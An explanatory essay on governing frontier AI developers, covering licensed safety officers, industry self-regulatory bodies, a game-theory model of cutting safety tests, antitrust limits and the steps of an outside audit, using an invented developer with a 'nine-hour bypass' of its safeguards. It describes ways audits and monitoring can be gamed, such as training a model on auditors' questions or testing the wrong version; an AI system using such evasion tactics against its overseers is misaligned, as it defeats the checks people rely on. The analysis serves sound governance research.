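Texas became the first US state to license software engineers, whose occupation is close to AI development, in 1998, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The state accepted experience in place of an examination until 2006. For some years after that, candidates had to take an examination in another branch of engineering. NSPE and its partners campaigned for a software engineering examination for people whose software affects public health, safety and welfare. NSPE's examples included software for emergency dispatch and power grids.

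The examination ran from 2013 to April 2019. NCEES, the national council that sets engineering examinations, announced in 2018 that it would discontinue the test. By then, only 81 people had taken it in five sittings, and another 19 had registered for the next. The council must review any examination that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and its committee saw too little prospect of growth to continue this one. By comparison, 29,838 people took the council's main professional engineering examinations in 2024–25, according to NCEES's *2025 Squared* (2026).

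One obstacle, according to the engineers' association IEEE-USA, was that candidates first had to pass a general examination in the fundamentals of engineering, which many competent software engineers had never studied. Those who had studied them could instead take the computer engineering examination, which also covers software design.

A better-designed path might have attracted more people, but probably not many more, because few software engineers needed the licence. Most American states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, which covers nearly everyone at a software company. The council stopped for lack of candidates and did not conclude that software was unsuitable for licensing.

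A voluntary licence in AI safety would probably fail for the same reason. Staff would have to study for a credential their employer did not require, and the employer would have little reason to encourage one meant to help staff refuse its requests. If a government wants licensed people to check frontier models, it has to require their approval for something.

### Whether licensing makes anyone safer

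The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from American midwifery a century ago. States began to license midwives at different times, so *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) could compare the change in maternal deaths in states that adopted a licensing requirement with the change elsewhere. It used death records for 1900 to 1940, a period when 22 states had such a requirement. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7–8%, from an average of roughly 650 per 100,000 births. Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War. If all the benefit went to the mothers they attended, deaths in that group fell by about 18%.

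States that required midwives to be licensed might also have been improving hygiene in other ways. Anderson and colleagues therefore looked at deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth, which better general hygiene should also have reduced. Licensing had no detectable effect on either. Maternal deaths had not begun to fall unusually fast before the laws took effect, which also suggests that the laws caused the improvement.

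Even the least demanding licences seem to have helped. In eight of the 18 states with data from before and after the change, a midwife could qualify by taking basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Laws of this kind reduced deaths by about 5%. Requiring an examination had no clear additional effect. Requiring a degree from a midwifery school may have had one, but the estimate is imprecise.

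Research on home repairs is much less favourable to licensing. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a website where customers request work and tradespeople bid for it. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with higher customer satisfaction. Customers also paid little attention to licences. The website took a median of six days to verify a licence before displaying a badge, so the researchers could compare the same tradesperson's success before and after the badge appeared. Their 2020 working paper, which drew on more than a million requests, reported that the badge had no detectable effect on hiring, while a first customer review had a clear effect.

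These findings are compatible because the midwifery laws introduced licensing where there had been none, while the website study compared stricter rules with looser ones. Anderson and colleagues note that earlier research on tightening or loosening existing rules, for dentists and nurses among others, also found little effect on health. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20–30% when states began to license midwives who had no nursing training. There was little evidence that the health of mothers or babies changed.

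The website study is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Farronato and colleagues warn that their measures would probably miss dangers that customers cannot see, harm to people other than the customer, and rare but serious mistakes. These are the main worries about frontier models. Reviews can replace a licence when customers notice bad work, such as a leak left by a plumber, but they are little use against a flaw in a model that nobody discovers until an attacker uses it.

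Midwifery in 1900 looks like a closer match for AI, because licensing would be new to AI too. But the midwifery laws worked partly because there were useful practices to teach. Midwives learned to keep their hands clean, to intervene less and to call a doctor when a birth went wrong. AI safety has some equivalents, such as testing the version that will be sold and recording failed runs, and it would be worth making sure everyone who approves a release knows them.

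The midwifery evidence supports credentialed autonomy much less. Many of the laws reduced midwives' freedom by forbidding them to use forceps or give drugs. The evidence shows that compulsory training and limits on practice can save lives. The case for a licensed safety officer depends on the claim that experts make safer decisions when their employers cannot overrule them, which none of these studies tested.

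### Whether a profession protects the public or its members

The usual complaint about professions is that they use their powers for their own benefit. Hall and Horwitz argue in *Midwifery Licensing* that laws preventing midwives from practising independently raise costs, reduce access to care and may make women and babies less safe. In the paper's title, they blame special interests.

The history of midwifery gives this complaint some support. In the early twentieth century, American doctors, who competed with midwives, blamed them for childbed fever, an infection that caused about half of all deaths in childbirth. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies from the time, which Anderson and colleagues review, found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Doctors often carried infections from other patients and used forceps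 too freely. The resulting licensing laws still saved lives, so a profession's selfish motives do not prove that the rules it wants are bad.

Professions' disciplinary records also draw suspicion. American medical boards take action against well under 1% of doctors in a typical year. Boards may be lenient, or few doctors may deserve punishment. Telling which would require an independent estimate of how many doctors had practised dangerously. Freidson, who took professionalism seriously, conceded in 1989 that professions rarely if ever perform as well as they claim.

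Arrow replies that doctors no doubt benefit from restricting entry, but could not have won the restriction without public pressure, which must have had deeper causes. He thinks the main one was patients' need for assurance. This explains why the public accepts a monopoly, but does not show that doctors provide this assurance in return. A more practical defence is that somebody has to judge expert work, and the alternatives have faults too. An employer may understand the work but profit from a bad decision, while a court is independent but slow and relies on expert witnesses from the same profession.

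Self-protection could be a worse problem in AI than in medicine. A panel of frontier safety experts would consist largely of people who had worked together at companies that compete for the same customers. They might excuse a former colleague, or set entry requirements that only the largest developers' staff could meet. A disciplinary board for AI would therefore need members from outside the field, published decisions and a right of appeal to a public body. These safeguards would limit the profession's self-government, but without them the public would have little reason to trust it.

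### A licensed safety officer at Tarn

Suppose the law forbids Tarn, the invented developer with the nine-hour bypass, from releasing a frontier model until a licensed safety officer signs a statement. The officer must confirm that Tarn tested the version it will sell, that the report includes the failed tests, and that the safeguards meet a published standard. The law also gives the officer the right to see every test record and to question the staff who produced them.

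The officer reads the tester's log and refuses to sign. Tarn and the licensing board both receive the reasons in writing. Tarn can spend six weeks fixing the safeguards, or it can ask a panel of the board to review the refusal within, say, ten days. A quick review matters because an officer has a personal reason to be too cautious. The officer may lose the licence if the model causes harm, but Tarn bears nearly all the loss if a harmless model isn't released.

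The law would also have to specify whether a signature is required for internal use as well as for public release. If AI systems ran most of the tests, the officer would be vouching for work that no person had done, and might have to repeat a sample of it independently.

The greatest weakness of this design is that Tarn employs the officer. In January 1986, Allan McDonald, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger in cold weather. His refusal did not stop the launch because his employer could have a more senior manager sign instead. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The company moved McDonald out of his job after he testified about the decision, and restored him only under pressure from Congress.

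A licence would have narrowed the choice of substitutes, but it would not have protected McDonald's job. This matters especially for AI because only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an officer who became known for refusing to sign could keep the licence and still struggle to find another job. Freidson's 1989 essay explains that professionals with many small clients can usually insist on their own judgment, while those with a few powerful clients often have to do as they are told. Freidson cites research on Chicago lawyers, in which the prestigious lawyers who served large corporations had less power over their clients than neighbourhood lawyers had over theirs.

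Dismissal is also a more immediate threat than discipline, since Tarn could fire the officer within a day, while the licensing board might take years to act against an officer who signed too readily. Owning shares in Tarn would add to the pressure to sign, because the officer would lose money by delaying a launch.

The law could reduce these pressures by requiring an outside body's consent to dismiss the officer, forbidding the officer to hold Tarn's shares, and keeping a refusal in force until another licensed officer had answered its reasons in writing. Some places go further for lawyers and doctors by restricting outside ownership of their practices. Even a strong ban on dismissal would not stop Tarn from choosing an agreeable officer, so the outside body would also need a say in the appointment.

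Britain's Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes powerful executives personally responsible instead of giving a veto to an expert below them. Financial regulators approve people for certain senior posts, and each person has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can punish that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A public authority decides whether the managers acted properly, rather than a panel of peers from a self-governing profession.

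One case under the regime resembles a premature model release. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the supplier running the system was prepared. The fine may not have frightened many executives, since it came five years after the failure and was small relative to bankers' pay. But it did establish that he personally should have asked for better evidence of the supplier's readiness.

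At Tarn, a similar rule would make the chief executive answerable for the release. Firing a safety officer who had refused to sign would then be risky for the chief executive, because the refusal would be evidence that the chief executive had been warned. The rule alone would not stop the release, since the British regime mostly punishes managers after something has gone wrong. A licensed officer could veto the release, and the chief executive's personal liability would give the officer some protection in doing so.

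## Industry bodies that police their members

A licensed safety officer could hold Tarn's model back for six weeks, but Tarn's rival would still release its own in three. An industry body tries to restrain both companies. Whether this works depends mainly on how likely the body is to notice a breach and how heavily it can penalize the offender.

### The race in numbers

Suppose Tarn and its rival each decide whether to test a new model fully or cut the tests short. If both test fully, each earns $100 million. A company that cuts its tests short gains $30 million by launching early, whatever the other does. Its shortened testing also costs the other company $50 million, partly in lost customers and partly because an accident with a badly tested model would hurt the whole industry's reputation. The table gives each company's earnings in millions of dollars.

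| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn tests fully | Tarn 100, rival 100 | Tarn 50, rival 130 |
| Tarn cuts tests | Tarn 130, rival 50 | Tarn 80, rival 80 |

Tarn earns $30 million more by cutting tests, whether or not its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore cut, and each ends up with $80 million instead of $100 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to the public, which could be much larger than the companies' losses.

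Now add an industry body. Let G be the gain from cutting tests, p the probability that the body detects a breach, and S the cost of the punishment to the offender. A company that cares only about expected profit will test fully only if

p × S > G.

If G is $30 million and the body catches one breach in five, a $100 million penalty has an expected cost of only $20 million, so both companies still cut their tests. If it catches two in five, the expected cost is $40 million and both test fully. The body could instead keep the lower detection rate and raise the penalty above $150 million. But if it caught only one breach in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion, which it might not dare to impose.

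S does not have to be a fine. It can include lost customers, dearer insurance, embarrassment or a ban on selling.

A company can avoid a voluntary body's fine by resigning. If resigning would cost Tarn $20 million in lost reputation, Tarn will resign rather than pay a $100 million fine. S is then effectively $20 million, which is less than G even if the body detects every breach. If only members may sell frontier models, resigning means giving up the market, so the body can collect its fine. Mandatory membership also applies the rules to the rival, so a careful Tarn is less exposed to the $50 million loss. But it does not reduce G, so the body still has to inspect its members.

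### Three bodies in older industries

The chemical, nuclear and brokerage industries have all tried to police themselves, with very different powers.

| Body | What it could see | What it could do to a member | What leaving would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals, 1990s) | Members' reports on themselves | Persuade; expel in theory | Some reputation |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Plants, records and staff, during long visits | Give it a poor rating in front of its peers; affect its insurance | Insurance and the regulator's goodwill |
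| FINRA (stockbrokers) | Trading data, and records and testimony on demand | Fine, suspend or ban | The right to do business |

The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. They assessed their own progress, and the association had apparently never expelled a company for failing to meet the codes.

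King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved its members' environmental performance in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's inventory of toxic emissions to follow roughly 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with relatively high emissions were also more likely to join. Members could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little, because outsiders could not tell which members were serious about it.

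A later study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care did reduce accidents at members' plants, by roughly two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the owner's property and kills its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. If so, a body without sanctions can teach companies to avoid harm to themselves but is much less useful when the harm falls on others. The association later required members to obtain outside certification.

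The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that utilities accepted it because they believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a stake in how well the others ran their reactors. INPO teams that included staff from other utilities spent about two weeks at a plant. INPO then graded the plant and revealed the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. The industry's insurer used the grades in setting premiums.

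Reactors became more reliable. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules over the same period.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's top executives, who soon left. Inspectors can also miss serious damage. Neither INPO nor the commission noticed that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until workers found the hole in 2002.

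INPO's success may be hard to repeat in AI because electric utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies. A utility that spent an extra month on safety did not lose customers to a competitor, so it had little to gain by cutting corners. When an OpenAI model misbehaves, some customers may lose faith in all AI, but others will move to Anthropic or Google. Frontier developers share an interest in each other's safety only to the extent that the loss of faith in AI hurts them more than a rival's lost customers help them.

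Stockbrokers are closer to AI developers in how fiercely they compete. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) governs more than 3,000 firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms that trade securities for customers have to join. FINRA writes the rules, subject to the SEC's approval. The industry pays for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA can change a minor rule at once, though the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. Larger changes often take a few months. Members can appeal a punishment to FINRA itself, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

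These powers have not prevented scandals. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, a stock exchange that FINRA's predecessor ran, were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse governing boards, with seats for the public. Bernie Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, was a former chairman of Nasdaq and owned a brokerage that FINRA supervised. After the scheme collapsed, FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers.

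More recent complaints concern FINRA's willingness to use its powers. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules, meaning that p × S is less than G. It also cites a study by SLCG, a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it applied the label to none, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. Labeling no firms is hard to defend, even though SLCG inferred its count from public records and may have an interest in finding fault.

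Thomas estimates that a similar body for AI might have about a dozen members. He thinks this would make them easier to watch, because a fraudster like Madoff would not have thousands of other firms to hide among. They would also be harder to punish, because banning OpenAI or Google would cut off many customers at once, whereas FINRA can ban a small broker with little effect on the market. The threat of a ban might therefore not be credible, and a threat to suspend a single model would be more believable.

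### The Frontier Model Forum and the plans to go further

AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its staff publish guidance on testing and on safety frameworks, and its members have agreed to tell each other about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Thomas noted in April 2026 that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the forum.

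The Forum has no legal authority or government supervision, and membership is voluntary. It cannot inspect a member against its will, block a release or impose a fine. Therefore p depends on what members choose to reveal, and S is close to zero. Sharing information can still be useful, because a company that hears about an attack on a rival can prepare for one itself. But the Forum resembles Responsible Care in the 1990s much more than it does INPO or FINRA.

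Hassabis's proposal, published on 14 July 2026, would create a stronger body. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that its board should have an independent majority and that it should answer to the US government. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved effective, open and closed models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body, while Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation.

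Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, objected to the voluntary phase. According to Kahn, he wanted a clear and precise route to mandatory rules, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. His objection is important because a developer with an alarming model could decline to submit it during the voluntary phase. Hassabis would also end that phase only once the tests prove effective, which could be disputed for years.

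Thomas, a law student at Harvard, would make membership mandatory from the start. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds for things like computing power or research spending to join the Frontier Model Forum. The agency would recognise the Forum as the industry's official body and have the final say over its rules and punishments. Each member would get a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors the agency approved. Thomas prefers this to having licensed private auditors compete, because the government's experts would have to repeat those auditors' tests to know whether they were valid.

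His example is a model that scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer has to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the developer releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum does nothing, the agency can go to court, a power equivalent to the regulator's role at Peach Bottom.

The Trump administration considered a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Developers had reason to welcome a standing body because it could make their treatment more predictable. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its best models temporarily,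 and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request. Both companies thought these interventions excessive.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The idea was still under consideration at the Treasury in mid-September, when the plan was for the body to report to a Treasury official. On 29 September the White House instead announced its accord with six companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the summer's safety failures. As of early December there was no public sign that Trump had signed the draft order.

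The accord is much weaker than the arrangement in the draft order. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it morally binding. The likely penalty for ignoring it is bad publicity.

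### Funding, access and measurement

The most useful criticism of these plans comes from people who support the general idea. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but that whether anyone trusts it will depend on its design. Two of the three used to advise government agencies on AI.

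They worry first about funding. When companies pay for their own evaluation, they say, the closest precedent is the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Hassabis and Thomas both propose industry funding. Thomas's fees would be compulsory, which is an improvement because a company could not threaten to stop paying after a bad result. But his plan also gives every member a seat on the board. Hassabis's independent majority would help limit the members' influence, although Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members of such boards can drift away from public priorities as their own interests change. In July, nobody outside government knew how the Treasury's plan would be funded.

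One proposal is to split up the work. People who take no industry money would write the standards, companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. This would protect the standards, but it requires funding from outside the industry. Congress could cut taxpayer funding, and critics could question the motives of philanthropic funders, as they already do with evaluators that have ties to effective altruism.

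Access is a bigger problem for Hassabis's plan than for Thomas's. Developers now decide for each release whether outsiders may test the model, and Hassabis's voluntary phase would leave that choice with them. Thomas's mandatory body could write rules requiring access, but his example, like Hassabis's tests, concerns the period before release. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were only testing or using internally. Nguyen and colleagues would cover such models by writing access and several years of funding into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. It was also unclear what access the Treasury's plan would have given. Any body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies, so it would need excellent security.

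Measurement may be the hardest problem, because none of these plans can work without reliable tests. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models reach the top score on a test, which then can't distinguish between them, and a certificate soon goes out of date as a system changes.

The race game shows why this matters even if the body is strict. Suppose that the body wrongly punishes a careful company with probability q. Tarn now compares the risk of punishment if it cuts tests with the risk if it doesn't, so restraint pays only if

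(p − q) × S > G.

With a $100 million penalty and a 40% chance of catching a breach, Tarn does better by keeping its tests if the body never punishes careful companies. If the body punishes careful companies 20% of the time, keeping the tests reduces Tarn's expected penalty by only $20 million instead of $40 million, and Tarn does better by cutting them. A harsher penalty would restore the incentive to test, but it would also fall on more innocent companies, and they would oppose it.

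Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model's score, and admitting that early results are provisional. Thomas also thinks process rules are easier to verify. Checking whether Tarn ran a required test on the right version is simpler than establishing whether the model is safe. Hassabis's plan depends more on tests of the models themselves, so it is more exposed to this criticism. Process rules are still best seen as a minimum, because a company can follow every step and release a dangerous model.

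### Standards that companies built first

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that governments tend to copy rules that companies have already made. Microsoft, for example, has a committee that writes its AI standard, an office that enforces it, and a review process that has handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019. The company once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. According to Gadinis, the European Union's AI Act copied this kind of system almost intact.

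That claim is too strong. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, two years before developers began to publish safety frameworks, and took much of its structure from older European product safety laws. The claim fits much better with the union's later code of practice for general-purpose AI and with the state laws that require developers to publish a framework. Even where it is true, copying what companies do can leave out the controls that would hurt them most, because companies may never have built them.

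Gadinis says companies cannot supply an independent check on themselves, and cites OpenAI's non-profit board, which failed to restrain its chief executive. But he also distrusts a new agency. He writes that after a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. That includes the SEC, so its supervision would no longer keep an industry body at a distance from the White House.

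One proposal is to copy accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for 25 years it was essentially a club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the accountants separated the board that wrote the standards from the industry that paid for it. Board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could join the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

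This is a practical answer to the funding objection because it shows that industry can fund a standard-setter without buying its members' loyalty, but the arrangement does not remove political pressure. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments demanded that the board relax a rule on how banks value their assets, and the board hurriedly did so without its usual consultation. Accounting also had an advantage that AI lacks, because companies wanted access to foreign investors and the SEC could reward reform with recognition. A standard-setter for AI would need someone to offer a similar reward, such as a government that bought only from developers who met the standard.

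### An agreed limit on capability

In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI called for frontier developers to agree on safety principles and share their research. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a proposal more ambitious than common tests. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

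A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure for such a limit, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid developers to go below some number until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

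Perplexity would be a convenient measure for an industry body. An inspector could calculate it quickly on a secret collection of text, without waiting for a model to finish a long task, and before the developer turned the model into a product. It is also a single number, so members would have less to argue about.

The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that a model can become much more capable while its perplexity stays the same. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write software or carry out long tasks, which need not make it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore respect the limit and still build a far more dangerous system. A limit on perplexity alone might even encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

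This is a good reason not to use perplexity as the only measure, but it isn't a reason to reject agreed limits in general. An industry body could combine perplexity with tests of hacking or research ability and records of the computing power used in each stage of training. Each addition would make cheating harder but disputes more likely. Someone would also have to inspect the models and punish any developer that exceeded the limit, whatever the measure. If developers only promise to stay within the limit, each one faces the same temptation as Tarn, with a much larger G.

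### When safety cooperation looks like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers are unlikely to get into legal trouble for agreeing to warn each other about attacks, but agreeing to hold back better products is much riskier, because customers get less than they would under competition.

In September 2026, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that customers had sued the four companies, claiming they had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, but the risk of a lawsuit may discourage companies from even discussing a joint pause.

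An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe designs. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar claim.

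AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep smaller competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and exemptions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request a ruse.

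The companies may not need such a broad exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, they can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would intend to sue. A favourable answer should be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but it would offer little protection for a long joint pause, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

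The inspections and penalties that would make a safety agreement effective in the race game would also make it look like a cartel, because a cartel that fixes prices also has to detect members who cheat and penalize them by more than they gain. The main difference is that a public agency can approve a safety body's rules, hear appeals and overrule it. Thomas points out that Congress gave brokers this arrangement by statute, which lets FINRA coordinate standards among rivals without antitrust liability. Congress would have to do the same for AI before developers could safely agree to punish one another for going too fast.

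## How an outside audit of a developer works

An industry body can punish Tarn for cutting its tests only if it learns of the cuts, and an outside audit is one way to find out. A single developer can arrange an audit without its rivals' agreement or an act of Congress, which helps explain why outside assessments of frontier developers already exist while an industry body with real powers does not.

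The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment complements a company's internal safety work and does not replace it. Internal teams know their systems well, and outsiders add specialist knowledge and a fresh view. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping final authority, but the point is sound because an auditor may come for a few weeks, and someone at the company has to run the safeguards for the rest of the year.

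The Forum describes three jobs for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, probe the model with their own methods, or provide extra staff and expertise. This last job is useful but does not involve checking the developer's claims, so a company that advertises its work with outside experts should say which job they did.

### From scope to follow-up

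Suppose Tarn has hired an auditor, and that choosing and paying the auditor may give it some influence. They first agree on the scope. Tarn would like the audit to cover the model it is about to sell, which its staff have prepared most carefully. But Tarn's engineers may also use a version with fewer safeguards, and the servers that store the weights may be less secure than the product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. They want audits to cover all of a developer's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Readers can spot a narrow scope if the report lists what the auditor left out and why, and they should be suspicious of one that doesn't.

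Next the auditor needs a standard, which can be the law, a technical standard, good industry practice or Tarn's own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted and detailed criteria exist for frontier AI, so the auditor will often rely mainly on the developer's framework. If that framework requires only "adequate" safeguards, Tarn will almost certainly pass. It is a warning sign if nobody can name a result that would have counted as a failure. The auditor can prevent this by writing down its questions, measures and pass marks before it sees any results.

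The access agreement sets out what the auditor may see, for how long, what it may publish and who resolves disputes. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors have rarely had more than a few weeks, and often only days. Some faced tight limits on the number of queries, and for others the model changed during testing. Tarn could promise broad access and then answer requests slowly until the time ran out. The auditor can expose this by publishing a list of the requests that Tarn refused or answered late. Brundage and colleagues think an unjustified refusal should count against the company, as it does in financial auditing.

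The auditor then gathers evidence by testing the model, reading records and interviewing staff. It may test the wrong version of the model, or Tarn may train the model on the auditor's questions, which would make the answers worthless. Auditors can hide distinctive text in their question sets to detect later whether a model was trained on them. They can also repeat some of Tarn's tests. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating tests often reveals problems, such as errors in the original testing or a score that changes when someone slightly rewords a question. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so small differences between the auditor's results and Tarn's are not suspicious in themselves.

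When the auditor judges whether the evidence supports Tarn's claims, the easiest mistake is to turn "we found no dangerous ability in three weeks" into "the model has no dangerous ability". Outsiders can usually catch this by comparing the conclusion with the description of the tests, but a poor judgement on sound evidence is harder for them to see. A second auditor who reached a different conclusion from the same evidence would expose it, so the first auditor has to keep good records.

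Tarn, the developer, gets a chance to reply before the auditor finishes. It may offer useful facts, such as that a worrying log came from a system it has since shut down, but it may also press for gentler wording. If the auditor publishes Tarn's objections and its answers to them, readers can see whether a conclusion changed because of new facts.

Tarn has a good reason to redact instructions for getting past its safeguards, but it also has an incentive to hide the nine-hour bypass. Readers can't see what Tarn removed, so the auditor has to tell them whether any of it was important. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the board the full report, having the auditor attest that the public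 summary is fair, and sending disputes over redactions to arbitration.

The published report should state the scope, the conclusions, the auditor's reservations and how much confidence the findings deserve. Tarn might prefer to delay the report until after the launch or not publish it. Outsiders will notice only if somebody announced the audit when it began.

Finally, someone has to check that Tarn fixed the problems. The report should name the version and settings it applies to, because findings go out of date as a system changes. A customer can then tell whether the audit is out of date by comparing that version with the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and the live product's settings continuously.

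### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

Evaluators with black-box access can only send a model queries and read its answers. With grey-box access they can see some of its inner workings, and with white-box access they can examine its weights and design. Each level of access supports different conclusions and carries different security risks.

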